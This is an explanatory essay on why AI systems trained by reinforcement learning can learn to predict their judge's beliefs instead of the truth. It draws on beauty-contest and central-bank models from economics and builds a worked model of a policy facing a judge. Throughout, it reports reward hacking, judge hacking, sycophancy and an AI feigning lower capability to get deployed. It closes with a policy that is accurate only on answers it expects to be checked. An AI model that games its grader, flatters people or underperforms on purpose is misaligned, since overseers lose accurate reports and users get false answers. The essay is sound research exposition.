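# When trained systems learn to predict the judge instead of the truth

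## How a judge's opinion becomes the target of training

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting the system so that outputs resembling the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it helpful, or good at mathematics and programming. The *policy* is the model being trained. The *judge* is the person, program or other model that scores its outputs. The *verdict* is the judge's score or decision, and the *ground truth* is the correct answer, whether or not the judge knows it.

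The judge's verdict is the only training signal, so the truth affects training only as far as the judge can recognise it. Where a judge holds a false belief, a policy gets more reward for repeating the belief than for correcting it.

### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built the training loop that much later work follows. They trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the score from the game or the simulator. Instead, a person watched two clips of a policy's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. Because people are far too slow to score every attempt, a second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict those picks. The policy then learned to behave in ways the reward model rated highly, and the person compared new clips. OpenAI's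 announcement of the same work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated figure that learned a backflip from about 900 picks. Those picks took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated practice.

The reward model gives every output a number, r. Under a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is

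1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Raters are equally likely to choose either of two outputs with equal scores, and they have a 73% chance of choosing an output that leads by one point. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the last step for language models, in which the policy learns to maximize the score r minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. Without the penalty, the policy may find outputs that r overrates, because r is only an estimate.

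Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the loop to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and ranked between four and nine of its outputs per prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train the reward model, then used the reward model to train the policy. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. On tasks where the prompt contains all the information needed for the answer, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. So training a policy to please its judges can make it more accurate, as one would expect when the judges can usually recognize a good answer. But the rankings were not meant to measure truth alone. The researchers asked the contractors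 to put helpfulness first during training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

### Who or what the judge can be

Human raters often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, the figure was 72%, and taking the majority vote of three raters raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Some of the disagreement was therefore individual noise, which voting can average away, but voting can't correct a mistake that most raters share. Reward models learn raters' shared leanings, both good and bad. Ouyang and colleagues' models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by raters they had never seen.

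A reward model adds errors of its own. As Liu and colleagues explain, it can be accurate on average over the comparisons it learned from and still fail as a target, because the policy moves towards outputs the model overrates, including kinds that were rare in the original data. *Reward hacking* means gaining reward through errors in the scoring while performance on the intended task stays the same or gets worse. A familiar example is long-winded answers that score well but that people dislike.

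*Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with a language model, mainly to save money. The AI judge picks the better of two answers or scores an answer against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the systems whose developers report using rubric-like criteria, though often with few details. DeepSeek-V4's developers go furthest, dropping the separately trained reward model for tasks that are hard to check, according to their technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The policy itself judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. The judge and the policy therefore presumably share many mistakes.

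Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained small models under different AI judges and had three stronger models score the results. Judges that agreed more with the stronger models did not always train the better policy. On medical questions, one policy scored 0.46 when trained under Grok 4.20 and 0.37 under GPT oss 20B, although GPT oss 20B agreed with the stronger models more often. The researchers did not establish which judging errors harmed training. They note that an overall agreement rate ignores how heavily each criterion is weighted and whether an error changes the ranking of rival answers to the same prompt, which is what the policy learns from. Because models also produced the final scores, a bias shared by all the judges could have gone unnoticed.

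*Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces opinion with an automatic check against known answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives as examples unit tests, which run a program to see whether it works correctly, and exact matching of answers in mathematics. This leaves no personal taste for a model to flatter, but it covers only what a program can check. The tests can also be wrong, which affects training much as a judge's false belief would. Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), point out that a coding model with the highest possible reward is one that also passes the erroneous tests.

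"Grader", "verifier", "metric" and "reward model" can all name something that scores outputs. Research on reward models and research on evaluation metrics both build automatic scorers of text, but Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, counted citations and found that the two fields draw less than a tenth of their references from each other.

### A judge who is right on 90 questions out of 100

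Suppose a judge without an answer key grades a test of 100 questions. The judge has an opinion on every question, is right on 90 of them, and gives one point to any answer that matches that opinion. A policy that always tells the truth scores 90, while one that always says what the judge believes scores 100.

| | 90 questions where the judge is right | 10 questions where the judge is wrong | Points | True answers |
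|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that tells the truth | true answer, 90 points | true answer, 0 points | 90 | 100 |
| Policy that says what the judge believes | true answer, 90 points | false answer, 10 points | 100 | 90 |

On the 90 questions where the judge is right, the truthful policy and the policy that predicts the judge give the same answers and earn the same points, so training on those questions alone can't favour one over the other, however much data there is. The policies differ only on the other ten questions, where the judge always favours the false answer. The truthful policy therefore scores ten points lower, even though it is right more often than the judge.

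Plesner and colleagues used group relative policy optimization, a common algorithm that samples several answers to the same prompt and measures how many standard deviations each score is from the group's average. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the judge marks Sydney as correct. If six of eight sampled answers name Canberra and score 0, and two name Sydney and score 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each Sydney answer then counts for +1.7 and each Canberra answer for −0.6, so the policy becomes more likely to name Sydney. If all eight answers earn the same score, training on them changes nothing.

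All this requires the judge's errors to be predictable. Suppose instead that the judge knows every answer but slips at random on one question in ten. The truthful policy still averages 90 points, and no other policy can be expected to score higher, because nothing reveals in advance which verdicts will be wrong. Christiano and colleagues modelled their raters in roughly this way, assuming a 10% chance that a rater picked a clip at random. Yet the same project also ran into a predictable error. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Raters misjudged depth in the same way each time, and the policy learned to exploit this. The researchers responded by drawing thick lines into the scene to make depth easier to see. Reward hacking that exploits a judge's predictable errors of judgment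 is called *judge hacking*.

If a developer finds and removes the ten bad questions, the verdicts favour neither policy, and the outcome depends on which one training reaches more easily. The essay *What Values May an AI Learn?* argues that honesty is no easier to reach. A model that predicts people's reactions already has to keep track of what they believe, so comparing a sentence with the listener's beliefs is about as simple as comparing it with its own. The argument concerns a toy system that learns its values only from reward, and the essay grants that language models start from human text, which probably does much to keep them decent. Mallen and Shlegeris also give weight to the starting point. They think many models finish training without some of the hacks that would have earned reward, because they never tried them.

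### Beliefs about beliefs

The Australian question also illustrates the orders of belief. A first-order belief is about the world, such as the policy's belief that the capital is Canberra. A second-order belief is about somebody else's belief, such as the policy's belief that the judge believes the capital is Sydney. A third-order belief is about somebody else's second-order belief, such as the policy's belief that the judge believes that the policy believes the capital is Canberra. Any belief above the first order is a *higher-order belief*.

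A truthful policy needs only first-order beliefs, which are beliefs about the world. To reliably say what the judge believes, a policy needs second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about the judge's beliefs, or something that serves the same function. It needs nothing more if the judge simply marks answers by whether they match the judge's own opinion. Third-order beliefs, which are about what the judge thinks the policy believes, start to matter when the judge considers why the policy gave its answer. For example, a judge who believes Sydney is the capital of Australia may reconsider after reading "Canberra" if they think the policy looked it up, but if they think the policy is flattering them, they learn nothing about the capital from the answer "Sydney".

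A policy can score well with a judge without having any belief about the judge, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computation in the network led to a high score. Suppose a policy tends to name a country's largest city when asked for its capital, and the judge wrongly believes the largest city is always the capital. The habit earns high scores and grows stronger, though nothing in the network represents the judge. Gehrmann recounts an example from before chatbots, in which researchers trained text generators on metrics that counted words in common with a reference text. The generators produced clumsy, unnatural sentences with excellent scores, and they seem not to have needed any belief about the metric to do so.

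A policy might instead represent the judge, work out what the judge probably believes, and answer accordingly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model *reward-seeking* to the degree that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour, even against the wishes of users or developers. They say this depends on context, so the same model may act out of habit in ordinary chat and reason about its grader in programming tasks.

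The two policies may score identically until the judge changes. If both learn that a geographer will mark the next test, the one with the habit still answers Sydney, while the reward-seeker switches to Canberra. Højmark and colleagues likewise note that a reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave alike wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They therefore alter what a model believes about its grader and observe what it does. Using this method, they found that some OpenAI training checkpoints follow their beliefs about what the grader wants.

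Mallen and Shlegeris give reasons to expect training to produce either a patchwork of habits or a policy that works out what will score well. Varied training should favour the second, because it can adapt at once to an unfamiliar task, where a patchwork of habits does badly. But developers may use only a handful of scoring methods, and then one habit for each could be enough. Habits are also quicker to run than reasoning about a judge. The difference matters after training because, as the follow-up essay *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses, near-identical behaviour in training can turn into radically different behaviour in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

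### Debate, consultancy and the stock market

When a model knows more than its judge, developers can try to improve the verdict by changing what the judge hears. In *debate*, two models argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. Each debater gains by winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's errors. In *consultancy*, a single model argues for one answer. Researchers use consultancy as the comparison for debate because the judge hears no opponent. In both procedures, the models' success still depends on the judge's verdict.

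Economists have studied this kind of payoff for decades. Someone who buys a share to sell next month will get whatever buyers are then willing to pay, which depends on what those buyers believe about the company and about each other. John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper contest won by the readers who best guess the popular choice. The company's real prospects affect the trader through other people's opinion of them, much as the ground truth affects a policy through the judge's opinion. Economists have modeled this incentive mathematically, so they can work out when someone forecasting opinion will depart from accuracy, and by how much. The analogy is imperfect because a market has many traders who forecast one another, while a policy often faces a single judge. The traders in these models also reason about what others believe, which a policy shaped by selection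 may never do.

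## Share traders who forecast each other's opinions

The newspaper contest comes from Keynes's *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936). Readers had to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose picks came closest to the average preference of everyone who entered. A reader's own taste is useful only as a clue to other people's. The other readers also want the prize, so they too are trying to guess what others will pick. Keynes thought players end up in "the third degree", trying to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and that some go on to the fourth and fifth.

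His degrees roughly match the orders of belief. A reader needs second-order beliefs to pick the faces that other readers find prettiest, and third-order beliefs to pick the faces that readers expect each other to choose.

Keynes also compared professional investment to Old Maid, a card game in which all the players know that one bad card is going round and try to pass it on before the game ends. A trader can likewise profit from a share they think is overpriced, as long as they sell it in time.

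### A contest with a right answer

Nobody can be wrong about which face they find prettiest, so Keynes's contest can't show how far forecasting opinion takes people from the truth. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, turned it into a game that has a right answer. A very large number of traders each name a number, a, without knowing the true value, θ. Trader i's payoff is

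−(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² − r(Lᵢ − L̄).

Lᵢ is the average squared distance between trader i's guess and everybody else's, and L̄ is the average of Lᵢ over all traders. The *agreement weight*, r, lies between 0 and 1. When r = 0, a trader's payoff depends only on how close their guess is to the truth. As r rises, distance from the other guesses lowers the payoff more. Because L̄ is subtracted, whatever one trader gains by being close to the others, the rest lose. The average payoff therefore depends only on how close the guesses are to the truth, and Morris and Shin use the average squared error to measure the traders' performance as a group.

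Each trader has two clues. Everyone sees the public signal, y, and everyone knows that the others have seen it too. Only trader i sees the private signal xᵢ. Each signal is the true value plus a random error, and its *precision* is 1 divided by the variance of that error. The public signal has precision α and each private signal has precision β. The best estimate of the value weights the signals by their precision:

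E[θ] = (αy + βx) / (α + β).

So a trader who wants only to be accurate gives the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). A trader who also wants to be near the others should name a mixture of the value they expect and the average action they expect:

a = (1 − r)E[θ] + rE[average action].

To find where this leads, suppose every trader puts a weight k on their private signal and 1 − k on the public one. In a large crowd the private errors cancel, so the average action is kθ + (1 − k)y. A trader doesn't know θ and so expects the average action to be kE[θ] + (1 − k)y. With this in the formula for the best reply, the private signal gets a weight of (1 − r + rk) × β/(α + β). In equilibrium, where no trader can do better by changing their weights, that has to equal k. Solving for k gives β(1 − r)/(α + β(1 − r)), which leaves the public signal with

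α / (α + β(1 − r)).

This weight differs from the accurate one only by the factor 1 − r, which shrinks the private signal's precision. Traders act as though their own information were less precise than it is. They are not making an error, because they learn from the public signal both about the value and about what everyone else has just read.

With α = 1, β = 4 and r = 0.75, and the value measured in dollars, the public signal is typically off by $1 and a private signal by 50 cents. A trader who cared only about accuracy would give the public signal a weight of 0.2, but in equilibrium traders give it 0.5. If a share is worth $100 and the public estimate is $101, accurate traders would name $100.20 on average, while traders in this game name $100.50. Their expected squared error is 0.5² × 1 for the public part plus 0.5² × 0.25 for the private part, or 0.3125. Without the public signal, they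 would rely on their private signals and have an expected squared error of 0.25. Adding the public signal would reduce that to 0.2 if they weighted it for accuracy, but it increases the error here because they also try to match each other.

Morris and Shin also write the equilibrium guess as a weighted average of beliefs of every order. The trader's own estimate of the value has weight 1 − r, their estimate of the average estimate has weight (1 − r)r, their estimate of what the others on average expect the average estimate to be has weight (1 − r)r², and so on. With r = 0.75 these weights are 25%, 19% and 14%, which leaves 42% for beliefs above the third order. The result therefore relies heavily on traders reasoning through many levels of each other's beliefs.

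It also depends on people having different private information. If everyone knows the true value, everyone names it. If nobody has a private signal, everyone names y, the best estimate available, and a more precise public signal always helps. Morris and Shin also show that the distortion reverses when people gain by differing from each other, so that people rely too heavily on their private signals. In *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) found across a wider class of economies that an incentive to act alike makes people more sensitive to public information.

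Anyone who relies on the crowd's average has a further problem. Averaging removes private errors but leaves the public error in place, so the public signal should get very little weight. With 100 traders and the precisions above, the average comes closest to the truth when each trader gives the public signal a weight of 1/401. At a weight of 0.5, half the public error stays in the average however many traders there are. Raters who share a mistake cause the same trouble for a majority vote. (The version with one policy and one judge has no crowd to cancel anyone's errors, which changes the arithmetic.)

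### When a public signal does harm

*The Economist* and others took this result as a reason for central banks to say less. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the harm arises only in unusual conditions. The table varies the precision of the public signal, with β = 4 and r = 0.75 held fixed.

| Public precision α | Accurate public weight | Equilibrium public weight | Squared error with accurate weights | Squared error in equilibrium |
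|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The equilibrium error grows until α reaches 0.5 and then shrinks. Svensson showed that, in general, making the public signal slightly more precise does harm only if α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). That expression peaks at 1/8, when r = 0.75, so private information has to be more than eight times as precise as public information for this harm to occur. At r = 5/8 or 7/8 it has to be more than 10⅔ times as precise, and at r = 0.5 or below a better public signal always helps.

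Traders would be better off with no public signal at all if α is below β(2r − 1), which is 2 in the table. The worked example, with α = 1, lies between this limit and the earlier one, so a better public signal would help, but having none would help more. Svensson thought both limits were far from real conditions. Central banks spend much more on forecasting than any single trader does, and he cited evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts are more accurate than private ones. Even if public and private information are equally precise, the public signal reduces the error. In practice, no one can remove all public information.

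Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in a reply under the same title. They pointed out that β(2r − 1) is close to β when r is close to 1, so a public signal may need to be nearly as precise as private ones to be worth having. They also questioned the assumption, which Svensson had kept, that public and private errors are unrelated, because the central bank and the traders may have absorbed the same mistaken conventional wisdom.

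Their example has two traders, r = 0.5, and a central bank with two sources, one of which shares an error with the traders' private signals. The bank can publish its best estimate from both sources, or ignore the source with the shared error and publish a less precise estimate. Suppose the shared error affects that source twice as strongly as it affects the traders. By their formulas, the traders' expected squared error is then 0.39 if the bank publishes its best estimate and 0.35 if it publishes the less precise one. But Svensson thought it more natural to assume that the shared error affects the source and the traders equally, for instance because the bank gathers its data from the traders. Publishing the best estimate is then much better, with an error of 0.20.

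James and Lawler (2007) continued the dispute by letting the central bank act on the economy directly as well as publish information. They found that in their model the bank should never disclose what it knows. Whether publication is wise evidently depends a good deal on what else a model includes. The overweighting is a more secure finding, since Svensson's objection doesn't affect it. Even in the last row of the table, where the signals are equally precise, traders give the public one a weight of 0.8 where 0.5 would be accurate, which makes their squared error more than a third larger than necessary.

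Morris, Shin and Tong also worried about what a central bank can learn from markets once traders follow it closely. The bank watches markets for news about the economy, but the better it influences traders' beliefs, the more those markets reflect its own opinion.

### Prices made of opinions about opinions

The payoffs in Morris and Shin's game directly reward players for agreeing. *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) showed that a similar pull towards public information arises in a market where traders simply buy shares and sell them later.

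The argument starts from a difference between one person's expectations and the average expectation of many people. Someone who expected to hold a higher estimate tomorrow would already have reason to raise today's, so a person's expectation of their own later estimate equals their present one. The same isn't true of average expectations, because each trader is forecasting people who have seen different private signals.

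Suppose again that the share is worth $100, the public estimate is $101, α = 1 and β = 4. The average estimate is $100.20. A trader who has to forecast that average knows that everyone saw $101, but can only guess at what the others saw privately, and their best guess is their own estimate of the value. So they take 0.2 × 101 plus 0.8 × their own estimate. Averaged over all traders, this forecast is $100.36. A forecast of the average forecast comes to $100.49 on average, by the same steps. Each round replaces another fifth of the remaining weight on the truth with weight on the public signal. After k rounds the weight on the truth is

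(β / (α + β))ᵏ,

which is 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512 for the first three rounds and only about 0.11 after ten. In the limit nothing but the public signal remains.

In Allen and colleagues' market, a company pays out its true value on a known final date. On each trading date before then, a new generation of traders buys the shares, to sell to the next generation. The last buyers care about the true value because they will receive it. Buyers one date earlier care about the last price, which depends on what the last buyers will believe about the value. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, so today's price is the average expectation of tomorrow's average expectation, and so on up to the final payout, apart from a random adjustment for how many shares are on offer.

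Allen and colleagues prove that, on every date but the last, the price is on average further from the true value than the traders' average estimate is. The price starts too close to the old public estimate and drifts slowly towards the truth. With three trading dates and extremely cautious traders, the weights on the truth are 0.512, 0.64 and 0.8. The example share would therefore sell on average for $100.49, then $100.36, then $100.20, although the traders' average estimate is $100.20 on all three dates.

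Extremely cautious traders are a limiting case. Traders who worry less about risk bet more heavily on their private signals, so prices reveal more of what they know and later traders can learn from those prices. If traders are indifferent to risk, or their private signals are nearly perfect, the price reveals the true value.

The extra lean towards public information also depends on how long traders stay in the market. Allen and colleagues also studied a two-date version in which traders stay until the payout. When the supply of shares is so erratic that prices reveal almost nothing, the extra lean at the first date disappears, because the traders no longer depend on what the next buyer thinks. The qualitative effect returns even if only some traders have to sell before the payout. Allen and colleagues also mention simulations by Bacchetta and van Wincoop in which the difference between short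 and long horizons was fairly small, so the size of the effect in real markets is uncertain.

### How many orders of belief people use

In Keynes's contest, a player who thinks two steps ahead may well pick the same faces as one who thinks ten steps ahead, so the picks don't reveal how far ahead a player is thinking. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran a contest that tells such players apart. Groups of 15 to 18 players each named a number from 0 to 100, and a prize of about $13 went to whoever came closest to a set fraction of the average. If the fraction is two thirds, a player who expects the others to choose at random, and so to average 50, should name 33. One who expects the others to name 33 should name 22. The next steps are 15 and 10, and the only equilibrium is for everybody to name 0.

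When the fraction was a half or two thirds, almost half of the first choices were close to the numbers that one or two rounds of this reasoning produce. No more than a tenth reflected three or more rounds, and nobody chose 0. Each round adds one order of belief, so one round requires a belief about what other players have in mind, and two rounds require a belief about what they believe about each other. The players whose choices fit the pattern therefore mostly stopped at second-order or third-order beliefs. Stopping there was reasonable, because the best number in the two-thirds sessions, given what the others chose, was about 25, and a player who had reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost.

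Newspaper and magazine readers with much more time and larger prizes behaved similarly to the students, who were playing for $13 and might not have tried very hard. Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999), in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, compared contests in the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. About 7,900 readers entered. They had one or two weeks to send in a number, and could win prizes such as $800 or two business-class flights to the United States. All three contests used a fraction of two thirds.

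| Contest | Entries | Average number | Winning number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* | 1,476 | 18.91 | 13 |
| *Expansión* | 3,696 | 25.47 | 16.99 |
| *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* | 2,728 | 22.08 | 14.7 |

The most popular choices were around 33, around 22 and the equilibrium, which was 0 or 1 depending on the rules. In the readers' comments, Nagel and colleagues found nobody who had stopped at exactly four rounds of reasoning. People seem to reason for one or two rounds, occasionally three, or else see where the reasoning leads and go straight to the equilibrium. Those who chose the equilibrium understood the game best but lost because they overestimated everyone else. The average in the *Financial Times* may have been low partly because the instructions illustrated the rules with a winning number of 20.

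Nagel's students played four rounds, seeing all the numbers after each one, and their choices fell quickly. When the fraction was a half, more than half of them named a number below 1 in the last round. The most common choice was still two steps of reasoning below the previous round's average, so the students had not started to think further ahead. Nagel attributes the fall to players moving in the direction that would have done better in the previous round, which fits about 73% of their changes. A group can therefore approach the equilibrium through trial and error without anyone working it out. Reinforcement learning is also trial and error, so the point at which people stop reasoning may be a poor guide to where a trained policy ends up.

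Neither contest has a true value to estimate. Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information*, tested Morris and Shin's game on 288 people in Strasbourg. For each pair of players, the computer drew a number between 50 and 450. It showed both players the same public signal and gave each a private one, all within 10 of the true number. Players lost points for missing the true number, for missing their partner's choice, or for both, depending on the agreement weight. The signals were equally precise, so a player aiming only for the true number would weight them equally. The table gives the weight players put on the public signal, using the second half of a stage wherever the researchers split the stage in two.

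| Agreement weight r | Equilibrium | One round of adjustment | Main sessions | Control sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 | not tested |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

At r = 1 any rule that both players follow is an equilibrium, and the table gives the one the game approaches as r rises towards 1. People leaned towards the public signal, and did so more as agreement counted for more, as Morris and Shin's theory predicts. But when accuracy and agreement both counted, they adjusted by less than one full round. Even when only agreement paid, they still gave some weight to their private signals, which their partner couldn't see.

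Part of the reason is that people misjudge what others believe. Cornand and Heinemann asked players to estimate the true number and then to estimate their partner's estimate. The private signal should get a weight of 0.5 in a player's own estimate and only 0.25 in the forecast of the partner's. In control sessions that asked for both before the players had practised coordinating, the weights were 0.51 and 0.43. The players forecast their partners almost as if the partners had seen the same private signal. This mistake doesn't explain the whole gap, though. When the researchers added it to a model of players who otherwise reason without limit, the predicted weight on the public signal was still higher than the weight most groups gave it. Shallow reasoning presumably explains much of the rest.

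Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009) found that models which sort people by their number of reasoning steps predict behaviour well when everybody has the same information and agreement matters a lot, but much less well when people have private information or agreement matters less. Cornand and Heinemann's game is of the kind these models predict less well, so their estimate of less than one round describes the average choice better than it describes any player's actual reasoning. Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019), in *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition*, also found a weaker reaction to public information than theory predicts, and attributed it partly to limited reasoning and partly to inattention to public announcements.

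Whether a public signal does harm depends on how far people reason. In the example with α = 1, β = 4 and r = 0.75, traders who start from accurate weights and make one round of adjustment give the public signal a weight of 0.32, and their expected squared error is 0.22. After two rounds the weight is 0.39 and the error is just under 0.25, about the same as with no public signal. They would be better off without the signal only from the third round, when the weight is 0.44 and the error is 0.27. Few people in these experiments went that far. Cornand and Heinemann proved that if everyone makes a single round of adjustment, a more precise public signal never does harm in Morris and Shin's game. Repeated play might still bring people closer to the equilibrium than their reasoning does, as it did in Nagel's contests, but Cornand and Heinemann's players showed no drift towards it in 20 or 30 rounds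 of play when accuracy and agreement both counted.

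## The finance model with one policy and one judge

Training is usually simpler than Morris and Shin's game. One policy answers, one judge forms an opinion, and the judge gains nothing by guessing what the policy will answer. Economists have also modeled this simpler case, using an office as the setting.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied firms that judge workers by their supervisors' opinions. In the set-up, as the blog post *Why Yes Men* explains it, a boss needs to know a number, such as the best setting for a design. An employee can estimate it, and harder work gives a better estimate. The boss has a rougher estimate and wants to reward effort, but if nobody learns the true number, the boss can only pay the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. An employee who can guess that estimate gains by shifting the report towards it. Prendergast showed that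 a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, because that keeps its workers honest.

No published work appears to apply Prendergast's model or the share-market models to AI training, so the version below is built here from Morris and Shin's payoff. The closest existing work is probably *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026). In its model, an AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, and the evaluation scores only some of them. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how far the evaluation drives behaviour, much as the agreement weight r does. Suppose two aspects matter equally, the evaluation scores only one of them (at its true importance), the weight is a half, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The system then puts 80% of its effort into the scored aspect. The model explains why a system neglects unscored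 aspects, but it doesn't cover a judge who scores everything and is predictably wrong, because it doesn't include beliefs.

Two other papers do model beliefs. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) treats sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, as a rational response by a system with a mistaken model of its situation. Such a system may stay sycophantic even when honesty would serve it better. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) gives a notation for what people and AI systems believe about one another. In its example, an AI system gains by being deployed and wrongly believes that a person can learn its capabilities only from its behaviour. It also believes that the person would lose by deploying a highly capable system, so it has a reason to appear less capable than it is.

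### The policy's best answer

A policy has to put a number, a, on something whose true value is θ. It has a shared signal y with precision α, which the judge has also read, and a private signal x with precision β. The judge has y and an independent signal z with precision γ, which the policy never sees. The errors in the three signals are unrelated, and neither party has any other information about θ. The judge's verdict is the best estimate from what the judge knows:

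v = (αy + γz) / (α + γ).

The policy's payoff is

−(1 − r)(a − θ)² − r(a − v)².

Training on verdicts alone corresponds to r = 1. With squared penalties, the best answer mixes the two expected values:

a = (1 − r)E[θ] + rE[v].

Morris and Shin's *Web Appendix for "Social Value of Public Information"* (2002) has the same rule for a game between two players, except that the second player also tries to match the first.

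The policy's best estimate of the truth is E[θ] = (αy + βx)/(α + β), as for a trader. To forecast the verdict, the policy can use y directly but has to guess z, and its best guess of z is its own estimate of the truth. So E[v] = (αy + γE[θ])/(α + γ). With this in the rule for a, E[θ] gets a weight of 1 − rα/(α + γ) and the rest goes to y. The policy's private knowledge x therefore gets a weight of

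[β / (α + β)] × [1 − rα / (α + γ)].

The first bracket is the weight an accurate answer would give it. The second is a discount for the judge's opinion, where α/(α + γ) is the share of that opinion drawn from material the policy has also read.

A policy values the same $100 share for a judge, with α = 1 and β = 4. The policy and the judge have both read a report that puts the value at $101.

| Agreement weight r | Judge's independent precision γ | Weight on private knowledge | Squared error | Average answer |
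|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate) | any | 0.80 | 0.20 | $100.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | $100.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | $100.40 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.76 | 0.202 | $100.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | $101.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | $100.60 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.23 | $100.36 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.208 | $100.28 |

With r = 1 and γ = 0, the judge knows only the report. The policy's private signal is typically within 50 cents of the truth, but the answer doesn't use it. With γ = 4, the judge is as well informed as the policy, and the weight on the private signal is 0.64, the same weight that Allen, Morris and Shin's traders reach after two rounds of forecasting. Their weight keeps falling with more rounds, but this one doesn't because the judge isn't forecasting anyone else.

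Real judges seldom score by squared distance, so the exact figures matter less than what they depend on.

### A bias the policy can predict

Suppose the judge adds a fixed amount b to every verdict, and the policy has learned this. The expected verdict rises by b, so the answer rises by r × b and the squared error by r²b². A judge who overvalues every share by $2 raises the answer by $2 when r = 1 and by $1 when r = 0.5. Better private knowledge doesn't reduce this shift, because the shift doesn't depend on β.

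*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces such a bias through training. It identifies a form of bias in human raters that predicts when the reward model will favour agreement over correctness. Training the policy then increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. As a remedy, the paper proposes choosing the policy closest to the usual result of RLHF among those no more sycophantic than the starting model.

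Training should not strengthen a bias that the reward model doesn't reward, and an experiment supports this. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies against small reward models and used two larger reward models as a stand-in for ground truth. The small reward models scored answers about the same whether or not they followed a user's wrong suggestion. After training, the policies' tendency to follow such suggestions had changed by no more than nine percentage points. The tendency was already strong before training, and the scores didn't penalize it either.

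Correcting a bias with a general rule risks overcorrecting. If developers subtract c from each verdict, the answer still moves by r(b − c), so subtracting more than twice the true bias is worse than making no correction. Wang and colleagues tried a penalty on long answers, a common fix for reward models that overrate length. Other AI judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's 66.6% of the time without the penalty and 60.4% of the time with it. The answers trained with the penalty were very short, and it may have removed useful detail as well as padding.

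### Checking some answers against ground truth

Suppose developers look up the truth for a random share q of the answers and score those by closeness to the truth. A policy that can't tell which answers they will check has an expected payoff of

−q(a − θ)² − (1 − q)(a − v)²,

which is the game above with r = 1 − q. The excess error, meaning the part that comes from matching the judge, is

r²αβ / [(α + β)(α + γ)²].

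Because the excess error is proportional to the square of r, the first checks reduce it the most. Checking 10% of answers removes 19% of the excess error, and checking half removes 75%. If the policy can recognize which answers developers will check, it gains by being accurate on those and matching the judge on the rest.

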